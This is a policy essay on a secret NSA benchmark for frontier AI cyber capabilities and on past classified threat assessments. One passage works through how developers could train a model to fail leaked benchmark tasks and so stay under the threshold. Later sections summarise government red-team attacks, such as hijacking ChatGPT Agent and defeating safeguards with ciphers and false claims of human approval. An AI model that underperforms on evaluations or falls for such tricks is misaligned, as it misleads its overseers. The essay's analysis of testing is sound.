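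The exclusion of open models is a larger gap. White House officials told major developers about it on the same day that Cairncross called for the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). CAISI found that GLM-5.2 in June had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. A capability that the NSA considers worth 30 days of private testing could therefore appear in a freely downloadable model a few months later, and users who run an open model themselves can remove its safeguards. Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for testing by a US intelligence agency, so the exclusion matters most for American open models.

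In mid-August the administration had not said which models were likely to be covered or when testing would start, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it does not appear to have done so since. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Those auditors would check the companies' controls, but not the NSA's benchmark.

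### Why keep a benchmark secret?

The NSA could build tasks from zero-day flaws, and publishing such a task would give the flaw to every attacker who read it. Even tasks based on known flaws could be revealing when taken together. Hickok (2026) strongly criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

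A published benchmark could also help attackers improve their own models, as Campus Technology pointed out, because anyone training a model needs a way to measure its progress. But attackers already have good public tests. For example, ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. Publishing the NSA's benchmark would add much to the danger only if it covered something that tests like this one leave out, which it may well do.

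Developers could also train their models on published tasks. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which means they do well on those tasks but not on new ones of the same kind. With a threshold, developers could cheat in either direction. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a threshold of 50, and that 30 of the tasks have leaked:

| Share of such tasks the model can really do | What its developer does with the leaked tasks | Expected score | Covered? |
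|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trains the model to pass them | 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 | Yes |
| 60% | Trains the model to fail them | 0 + 0.6 × 70 = 42 | No |

Only the weaker model gets the label. A developer might want the label to impress government customers, or might want to avoid it because of the delay it brings.

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows why private tasks are useful. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 75% on a well-known public test of software engineering, while Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The wider gap might mean that GLM-5.2 had learned from the public test, but the two tests also measure different skills.

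CAISI kept the PortBench tasks private and still published a description of the test, the scores and their margins of error. So the arguments for secrecy are much better for some parts of the NSA's system than for others:

| Part | Who can see it | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Cleared officials | Strong, because they may expose undisclosed flaws and developers could train on them |
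| The threshold | Cleared officials, and others "as appropriate" | Moderate, because a developer could aim just below it |
| Scores and labels | Cleared officials, and others "as appropriate" | Weaker, because CAISI has already published cyber scores for leading American models |
| The framework | Companies that take part | Weak, because officials did not classify it |

Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants safety benchmarks to be public and interpretable (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). He contrasts the uncertainty about AI safety with recent mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that others could check. The comparison is limited because a test, unlike a proof, can stop being reliable once its tasks are published.

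### Mistakes that only the NSA could find

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. Combining the two jobs is not unusual. The Associated Press gives the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and sets national safety standards. But that agency publishes its crash data, so a car maker or a university can dispute its conclusions.

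CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 explains how the centre ran its tests, so readers can see what kinds of error are possible. The model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when testers left out a prompt supplied by Z.ai. CAISI's scores on one software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because they set up the models differently. The centre reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check its own work. Anyone with enough computing power could download the model and repeat the public tests.

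The choice of tasks can matter even more than the set-up. The report includes two public cyber tests, ExploitBench and a collection of hacking exercises called CTF-Archive:

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

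If the NSA set its threshold at 50% and used ExploitBench, only Mythos Preview would exceed it. With CTF-Archive at the same threshold, GPT-5.5 would exceed it too, and would have the highest score. If OpenAI learned only that GPT-5.5 was covered, it could not tell whether the model was unusually dangerous or the NSA had chosen tasks that happened to suit the model.

Chance can also affect whether a model near a threshold scores above or below it. Suppose the threshold were 40% on ExploitBench, just below GPT-5.5's score. If the ± figures are standard errors, as in the report's charts, a model whose true score was 40.7% would be only 0.7 ÷ 1.1 = 0.64 standard errors above the threshold and would score below it in about 26% of tests. Competent testers would therefore run the test several times. The NSA's testers may do so, but outsiders cannot check.

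The NSA's director has to consult several other officials, who can see the evidence and may spot mistakes. This offers some protection, but the officials all work for the same president, and the director does not have to follow their advice. Hickok adds that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Members of Congress can still ask for secret briefings, as the Senate's intelligence committee did over DES, though those briefings did not let sceptics check the evidence themselves.

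### The NSA as judge and user

The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems and protects American ones, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at finding flaws. In late August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." DiMolfetta reported that Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part in the testing.

That wish goes further than the order, which offers the government access only to covered models. The reason may be innocent, since the NSA can't tell which models pass the threshold without testing some that fail. But the NSA also hopes access will speed up its own acquisition of leading AI technology, according to *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026).

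These interests might conflict if, during the 30 days, the NSA's testers watched Larkfield's model find an unknown flaw in software that both American banks and foreign ministries use. The agency's defenders would want the software's maker to fix it, while its spies might prefer to keep it secret. The order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to collect such flaws and arrange for fixes, but it does not expressly require the NSA to report what it finds while testing models. The government has long had a process for weighing such choices across agencies, and most of the decisions are secret.

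The agency's interests could also affect the threshold. A low threshold would give it early access to more models, but an agency that wanted to buy a model might hesitate to give it a label that annoyed the developer. There is no public evidence that either incentive has influenced a decision or that the NSA has misused its access.

One good reason to involve the NSA is that it employs people who break into computers for a living, and they are well placed to judge whether a model would help someone else do it. Few civilian agencies could match their experience. The NSA also has a defensive role, and in December 2026 it urged other agencies to strengthen their encryption because of advances in AI. Budd wanted CAISI's work published, but he also praised the NSA's expertise and asked for the two to work together.

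The order allows for some protection against misuse by making government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, among other things. Larkfield could ask for a term that lets the NSA test the model but not use it in operations. Only the participants know whether the framework already contains such a term.

### What the sharing clause could fix

The clause on sharing assessments "as appropriate" could largely answer the objection about errors. If officials gave Larkfield its scores, the settings they used and a general description of the tasks, its engineers might notice a missing prompt or a crash the testers had counted as a failure. Researchers with clearances could rerun the tests, and officials could prepare a sanitised version for everyone else. None of this would require a new order, although the usual rules on clearances and need to know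 would still apply.

Sharing the benchmark would do less to limit the NSA's control over both the standard and the decision. Outsiders could point out a bad decision, but the NSA's director could ignore them, and there is no appeal. Sharing would address Koopman's complaint that developers cannot see the benchmark, but not his complaint that they cannot contest it. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would go further by putting cleared outside assessors between developers and the agencies.

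The clause does least to address the NSA's interest in using the models. An assessment of a model's abilities doesn't show what the agency did with the model for 30 days. Researchers could not tell from a single report whether the threshold was moving in ways that suited the NSA, but they might notice if they received assessments of many models over several years.

Officials have discretion over all of this, because the clause sets no deadline and no minimum they must share. By December 2026, no developer or researcher appears to have publicly reported receiving an assessment.

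## Past threat assessments that outsiders could not check

No government has published a classified AI threat model, so outsiders cannot say how often such models are wrong. They can learn more from older threat assessments, because inquiries, freedom of information requests and fieldwork have since exposed the evidence behind some of them. These cases help explain how officials go wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it happens, because people mostly investigate assessments they already distrust.

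### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of poisoning villagers and fighters in Laos and Cambodia. The alleged weapons were trichothecenes, toxins that some moulds produce naturally. Two State Department reports in 1982 listed about 400 attacks. Many of the witnesses were refugees who belonged to the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the Laotian communists. They described a yellow rain falling from aircraft, and some handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots a few millimetres across.

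In *The Yellow Rain Affair*, Meselson and Robinson (2008) reconstruct the episode in detail. They are leading critics of the charge, but much of their evidence comes from telegrams by the government's own investigators.

The toxin theory was new when Haig announced it. Sharon Watson, an Army toxicologist, noticed in July 1981 that the refugees' symptoms resembled trichothecene poisoning, according to the magazine Fungi. On 31 August Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, asked a government scientist to prepare a report for public release. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the scientist objected that nobody had confirmed the tests, but Burt overruled her. Haig gave his speech two weeks later.

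Almost all the positive tests came from one contractor's laboratory at the University of Minnesota. Its staff had worked with much larger amounts of the same toxins, and traces left on equipment can contaminate a sample. Other laboratories found nothing:

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Positive for trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 blood and urine samples | Nearly 40% |
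| US Army laboratory, Maryland | 251 environmental samples | None |
| Porton Down | About 50 environmental and 20 biomedical samples | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 samples | None |

If more than 1.2% of such samples had contained detectable toxin, the Army would have had less than a 5% chance of getting 251 negative results, which is the standard applied earlier to the nuclear classifier. The Army and Porton laboratories also tested the sample in which Minnesota had reported the most toxin, 143 parts per million. Neither found any, though both should have been able to detect a few parts per million.

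Army researchers later injected monkeys with one of the toxins and concluded that a blood test would be useful only within about six hours of exposure, but the refugees had given blood weeks after the alleged attacks. In April 1987 an internal report at the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center listed positive results for 24 (16%) of 146 people it identified as controls. Its author concluded that the blood and urine samples were not evidence of toxin weapons.

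A simpler explanation for the yellow spots began to emerge in January 1982, when a scientist at Porton Down looked at a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. The American public heard about the pollen in November, when officials said it would help the toxin stay in victims' lungs and Watson called it a "very clever, clever mixture".

Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf, which made little sense for a weapon made in the Soviet Union. Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, heard a description of the spots and concluded that they were bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched bees near Chiang Mai drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots on an acre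 or more in a few minutes. The bees flew too high to see easily.

None of this required secret information. Chinese scientists had traced a similar scare to bees in a 1977 journal article, but Western investigators did not learn of the article until 1983.

American interviewers had also encouraged mistakes. In 1979 an Army team's interpreters selected only refugees who said they had witnessed chemical attacks, and the team began its questionnaire by asking about their health "prior to this incident". From November 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense departments checked such accounts more carefully. One man who had said he saw attacks on a village told the team, when questioned, that he had heard about them from others. A former resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, and had seen no evidence of any.

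In November 1985 the team told Washington that its information on the Hmong was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government never acknowledged this publicly, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it through the Freedom of Information Act.

Britain was slow to publish too. A defence minister confirmed in March 1985 that Porton Down had studied yellow rain, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament. The earliest public source that Meselson and Robinson give for Porton's negative tests is a parliamentary answer from May 1986, four years after the testing began. Porton's scientists had told Meselson their main findings when he visited in November 1984. In a letter filed with his memorandum, *Visit to Porton* (1984), he wrote that the facts were very different from what the State Department's staff were telling its leaders. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues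 asked officials to move the investigation into normal scientific channels.

The United States never withdrew the charge. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) pointed out that the Reagan administration repeated it in a 1987 report to Congress. The medical intelligence centre argued that the toxins had decomposed before other laboratories tested for them, and that most attacks had stopped by the time the joint team arrived. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reanalysed declassified records and concluded that the evidence strongly but not definitively supported the use of chemical or biological weapons.

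The case against the charge is much stronger than the case for it, although bee droppings do not explain every account. A minority of refugees described smoke or powder in other colours, and an attack could have left no sample. But Meselson and Robinson found no experiment showing that the toxins would have decomposed in storage, and nobody recovered a confirmed chemical munition, though more than half of the 60 interviews summarised in Haig's report mentioned rockets.

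The yellow rain allegation was about past events, while an AI threat model is mostly a forecast. But one agency's classified test could decide an AI assessment in the same way, and another agency's failure to reproduce the result could stay secret, as Porton's did. Outside scientists also have no access to the NSA's cyber benchmark, whereas the yellow rain sceptics could at least get hold of the leaves.

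### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium from Hong Kong. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for reactors or bombs. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets.

On 2 July 2001 the CIA reported that the dimensions of the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy matched those of the Zippe centrifuge, a published design from the 1950s. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the dimensions did not match. It concluded that the information available at the time had indicated the tubes were meant for rockets.

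The CIA and its military counterpart also thought Iraq was paying unusually high prices, which suggested that it had an important use for the tubes. The Energy Department had already checked the price by asking an American manufacturer for a quote, which was higher than what Iraq had negotiated, according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*.

Both sides in this dispute had clearances. The problem was that the Energy Department's experts lacked influence over the assessment. Brookings describes them as "effectively shut out", and the CIA analyzed the tubes at least once without them.

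Their dissent did appear in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies. Its main text called the tubes and other purchases "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. In brackets, it added that the Energy Department agreed that the programme had restarted but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the disagreement did not matter.

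The State Department's intelligence bureau went further and saw no compelling case that the programme had restarted, a view the Senate committee later endorsed. Officials publicly played down both departments' doubts about the tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

United Nations inspectors, who could visit Iraqi factories, told the Security Council in March 2003 that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq later that month.

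A second inquiry, the WMD Commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Its members and staff reviewed thousands of pages, from raw operational reports to articles in the President's Daily Brief, and interviewed hundreds of current and former officials. Few outside critics could get such access. The public version of the Senate report has whole paragraphs deleted between its conclusions about the tubes.

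Specialists could disagree about an AI model in a similar way. If a model gave a detailed answer about a weapon, an intelligence analyst might be alarmed because the answer resembled a known design, while a weapons scientist might see that the weapon it described would not work. If their agency told the developer only that the model was dangerous, the developer would not know that the scientist, who was best placed to judge, had disagreed.

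### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies believed that people had inhaled spores accidentally released by a military laboratory.

Emigrants' accounts had reached the Western press by late 1979, and American agencies had intelligence that they did not publish. The Soviets held the best evidence. The Office of Justice Programs' *Anthrax* reports that most of the hospital records later turned out to be lost or held by the KGB. Outside scientists could not properly check either government's explanation, and some accepted the Soviet one, including Meselson, the critic of the yellow rain charge.

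In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the Sverdlovsk region for the Communist Party in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. Meselson and the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin then went to the city with other scientists. They lacked most of the medical records, so they relied heavily on interviews with families to work out where the victims had been.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility. Livestock had died along the same line beyond the city. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak.

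Contaminated meat does not easily explain the pattern. Suppose the strip held 5% of the city's people (an invented figure). If shops across the city had sold the meat, the chance that five unrelated victims all came from the strip would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. A single shop inside the strip could have produced a cluster of victims, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the victims and the livestock lined up with the wind.

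Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter, according to PBS Frontline. American officials had also claimed that the facility was mass-producing anthrax, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The map of victims supports their account of the accident but cannot show how much anthrax the facility was making.

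Sverdlovsk shows that secret analysis can do better than open discussion. American agencies had the right explanation more than a decade before the fieldwork, while some scientists who debated the question openly were wrong. The scientists could criticise each other's reasoning, but that did little to correct false information from the Soviet government.

Meselson was right about yellow rain, where he could examine samples and interview refugees, and wrong about Sverdlovsk until he could investigate there. In both cases, access to physical evidence and witnesses mattered more than whether the discussion was open or secret. Similarly, an intelligence agency could be right about a foreign group's use of AI while public experts who rely on published material are wrong.

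But the agencies' success was little use to outsiders at the time. In 1985 the American government was making two serious charges about Soviet biological or toxin weapons, both resting partly on unpublished evidence. One was right and the other was almost certainly wrong, but citizens who judged them by whether they trusted the government would have believed both or neither.

### A bioterrorism threat model under review

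The closest precedent for a government AI threat model is the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security completed in 2006. President George W. Bush had ordered in 2004 that the government produce an assessment every two years to guide spending on defences. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, built the model, and the department originally classified its report as SECRET.

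The department asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the methods. The committee had 13 members and published its review as National Research Council (2008). Its chapter on the model, the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, explains how the calculation worked:

1. The model divided an attack into 17 stages, from how often a group would try to whether anyone would detect the release. They included the choice of a target and of one of 28 biological agents.
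2. Experts, mostly from Battelle, estimated the probability of each possible outcome at each stage.
3. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path through the stages, as in the invented attack on the water utility.
4. Separate simulations estimated how many people would die at the end of each path.
5. The computer multiplied each path's probability by its deaths, added up the results for each agent and ranked the agents.

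One agent alone had 192,928 paths. A typical path had a probability of about one in ten billion and might lead to tens of thousands of deaths. At 20,000 deaths, such a path would add 0.000002 expected deaths, so the ranking depended on summing many tiny estimates.

#### Terrorists who never change their minds

The committee objected mainly that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities, as engineers treat earthquakes. Real attackers can see new defences and choose a different target.

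As an invented example, suppose experts estimate a 70% chance that a group attacks target A, killing 100 people, and a 30% chance that it attacks target B, killing 80. The expected number of deaths is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94. New defences would cut the deaths at A to 20. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected number falls to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38. But if the group notices the defences and switches to B, 80 people die. The model would make the defences look about four times as useful as they were.

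The committee wanted the analysis to determine the attackers' choices instead of having experts supply them beforehand. The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) replied that the department's experts had considered terrorists' aims when they set the probabilities. It also argued that the committee's alternatives assumed that attackers always knew which option would do the most damage, which even the government could not always predict.

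This criticism of the alternatives is fair, but it does not justify the fixed probabilities, because they would still stay the same when someone used the model to test a new defence.

#### Mistakes that outsiders could find

The committee also found an error in the formula for repeated attacks. If a group that has carried out one attack has a chance *p* of getting away with each further one, then the expected total is:

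1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

The 2006 report had a different formula. After the committee pointed out the mistake, Battelle offered another, which was also wrong:

| Chance of getting away with each further attack | 2006 formula | Battelle's replacement | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 attacks | 3 attacks | 2 attacks |
| 90% | 1.25 attacks | 91 attacks | 10 attacks |

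The model multiplied this number by the deaths from a single attack, so a mistake in it could directly affect the result. But the committee chose 90% only as an illustration and did not claim that the real model contained a figure that high. The department accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said that error did not affect the results.

Other parts of the model were needlessly complicated. Experts often gave a range of probabilities for a single event, and the computer sampled from these ranges 500 times for each agent. The committee showed that using the average probabilities would have produced the same overall distribution of deaths. If an expert thinks an event's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, for instance, the event has a 20% chance of happening, so the model can use 20% without sampling.

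The department also divided every result by the total risk, so that the 28 agents' scores added up to 1. It did not publish the total. The effect is easy to see with three invented agents:

| Agent | Expected deaths | Score | Deaths after a defence cuts all three by two-thirds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 200 | 0.6 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.3 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 33 | 0.1 |

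A defence that saved two-thirds of the victims would not change any of the scores. The committee complained that nobody could reproduce the results or check them independently without the missing total. Leaving out the total was not necessary for secrecy, because the department classified the scores as well.

The department replied that it had explained the method, that White House officials wanted relative risks, and that it could easily undo the division. Even if all that is true, explaining the method did not give the committee the total. A ranking can help officials decide which agent to study first, but they need the actual numbers to decide whether a defence is worth its cost.

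#### What happened after the review

The National Research Council committee recommended simplifying the model, reporting actual risks, and documenting the mathematics and data well enough for scientific peer review. It also wanted an independent panel of senior experts to oversee the repairs, and advised that nobody base decisions on the model until they were finished.

The department objected that the committee had been much kinder in an interim report, where it called the method adequate but incomplete. The committee explained that it had not seen the full assessment when it wrote that report. The department answered that it had sent copies to the chair and another member months before the report came out.

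The department also accused the committee of reviewing the wrong medical model. It said the committee had criticised a method proposed for the 2008 assessment, and that the 2006 assessment had used this method for only six of the 28 agents. Some of the criticism drew closely on an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had attended part of one briefing. In its published report, the committee thanks Lipsitch for letting it paraphrase his remarks but does not settle whether they applied to the 2006 model.

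Parnell and colleagues, who served on the committee, said that nothing in the 2008 version would change the committee's assessment of the method. The Department of Homeland Security promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to incorporate credible and substantiated criticism. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy group in Washington, later complained that the department's risk assessments still gave little weight to what was known about adversaries' intentions and abilities.

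Outsiders can check the formula for repeated attacks by hand, but they cannot tell who is right about the medical model without the SECRET report. The department also reviewed the committee's report for security before publication, and the committee then revised a few statements that it thought readers might misinterpret.

The 2006 model has most of the parts of an AI threat model, but lacks an estimate of where AI helps. An institute might add this by raising the probability of success at one stage. It would then also keep the model's fixed choices, and could miss that a group might switch to a different agent or target because AI had made that route easier.

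### Where the errors came from

Some assessments were wrong partly because officials kept disagreement from people who needed to hear it. During the yellow rain affair, CIA officers in Southeast Asia questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers and found no credible evidence of chemical or biological weapons. According to Meselson and Robinson, one of these officers, now retired, wrote that senior policymakers and analysts elsewhere in the agency "did not like the answer". Clearances and need-to-know rules make disagreement easier to withhold, because people who never hear of it cannot ask about it.

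But sharing the dissent is not always enough. Readers of the Iraq estimate could see that the Energy Department disagreed about the tubes, but most agencies still backed the CIA's view. The bioterrorism model used the experts' group consensus for its probabilities, so later readers could not see whether anyone had disagreed.

Untested assumptions caused other mistakes. CIA analysts assumed that Iraq was paying too much for its tubes, which a single request for a quote could test. American officials assumed that someone had put the pollen in the yellow samples on purpose. Testing that required somebody who knew about bees, and a government that consults only people with clearances might never meet such a person. The Homeland Security committee's objection to fixed probabilities likewise came from the study of decisions, not secret intelligence about terrorists.

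Independent replication was also lacking. Haig announced the toxin charge before a second laboratory had confirmed it. Porton Down and the US Army later failed to reproduce the results, but this did little to correct the public record while their findings stayed secret. The bioterrorism assessment could not be replicated at all because the total was missing.

Several agencies can agree on a conclusion without having checked it independently. Suppose an agency's experts are right 70% of the time about questions like the tubes, and the tubes were initially as likely as not to be for centrifuges. If five agencies investigate independently and all conclude that the tubes were for centrifuges, the odds that they were are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If four of the agencies simply accept the first one's analysis, the probability is still only 70%. Outsiders told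 that five agencies consider an AI model dangerous could not tell which case applied unless they also knew how many of the agencies had tested the model.

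## What secrecy costs developers, researchers and other governments

Engineers can repair a weakness quickly if testers tell them exactly how they found it. In July 2025 CAISI's testers attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They found two software flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacked the AI. The attack worked about half the time and let them take control of the computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

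A developer that learns only that its model failed has much more work to do. Suppose one of a safeguard's 16 parts is faulty, and the testers report only "pass" or "fail". The engineers could replace eight parts and ask for a retest to learn which half contained the fault, then repeat this with four parts, two and one. That takes four retests, or about four months if each takes 30 days. If the testers were wrong, the engineers could spend those months looking for a fault that did not exist.

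### What developers publish about government tests

OpenAI and Anthropic described several tests by CAISI and UK AISI in 2025, but in very different amounts of detail:

| Test | What the developer disclosed | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Two flaws, an outline of the attack, the success rate | Fixed the flaws |
| UK AISI on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | That the institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses | Fixed some weaknesses and retrained some monitoring software |
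| Both institutes on Anthropic's safeguards | The kinds of attack, such as ciphers and false claims that a human had approved a request | Fixed the holes and redesigned part of the system |
| Both institutes on the abilities of Claude Opus 4 | The names of the testers and the subjects they covered | Nothing reported |

The details in the first three rows come mainly from posts that both companies published in September 2025. The last row comes from a system card in which Anthropic said the institutes had tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber risks and autonomy, but gave no scores. The institutes were more open in late 2024, when they published joint reports with scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

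Developers have a good reason to say more about safeguards than about abilities. Describing a trick for getting past a safeguard does little harm once engineers have blocked it, whereas a dangerous ability stays in the model. But readers then learn that the safeguards improved without learning how dangerous the model would be without them.

The reported changes also don't show that classified knowledge made a difference. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary hacking with a known way of misleading AI models, and skilled outsiders could have found it.

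### A result that anyone can dispute

In April 2026, UK AISI published much more about the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. It tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks, which in this case imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second range, which included industrial control systems. The institute warned that its ranges had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty.

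A reader can use these details to judge what the result shows. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the result is a poor guide to how often the model would succeed. The test also had no defenders, who could lower the success rate. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step (an invented figure), the chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.95³², or 19%. A 30% success rate would then fall to about 6%.

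Critics can reject the 5% figure or the institute's 20-hour estimate and explain why. If officials had announced only that Mythos Preview was above a secret threshold, outsiders would have had no figures to dispute.

### The encryption warning of 2 December 2026

When the American government warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption, it gave the public almost no information to debate. Most internet traffic has long relied on two families of methods, RSA and elliptic curve cryptography. Both depend on mathematical problems that nobody is publicly known to be able to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve them, so NIST has issued standards for "post-quantum" methods that should withstand attacks from one.

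For a week before the warning, people online had claimed that an AI company had broken the encryption behind online banking. Nolan reported in *‘This isn’t over’* (2026) that Elon Musk helped spread the rumour. Experts criticised Anthropic's silence for adding to the panic, according to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*.

On Monday 30 November Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack lattice cryptography, which hides information in a regular grid of points with hundreds of dimensions and is the basis of some of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic had first shown its work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. The company said the attack had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice it had studied. By Wednesday the NCSC had advised organisations to keep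 to their existing upgrade timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

Then, on the same Wednesday, the NSA issued its warning. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, describe the two statements that came out that day:

- On its own, the NSA said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some encryption already in use. It called this, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat", and told operators of national security systems to speed up their upgrades immediately.
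- Together with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

In published guidance, the NSA also told those operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. The agency did not say that anyone had broken them. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

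Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said they "strongly support" the government's guidance, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's internet traffic, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Cloudflare also moved its deadline for post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*.

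Within the next day, an American official said the warning was not about Anthropic's published result but would not name the companies involved, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery. He would not say which methods it affected or whether it required a quantum computer, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

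Newspapers have since reported some of the missing details, citing only unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises two of these reports. The Financial Times reported that unpublished breakthroughs by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this by 4 December.

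### Can both statements be true?

IT Pro's *Confused by warnings?* said that the NSA disagreed with the rest of the government, though the NSA had signed both statements. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told IT Pro that the statements were "answering different questions", one about attacks today and the other about data that adversaries are storing to decrypt later.

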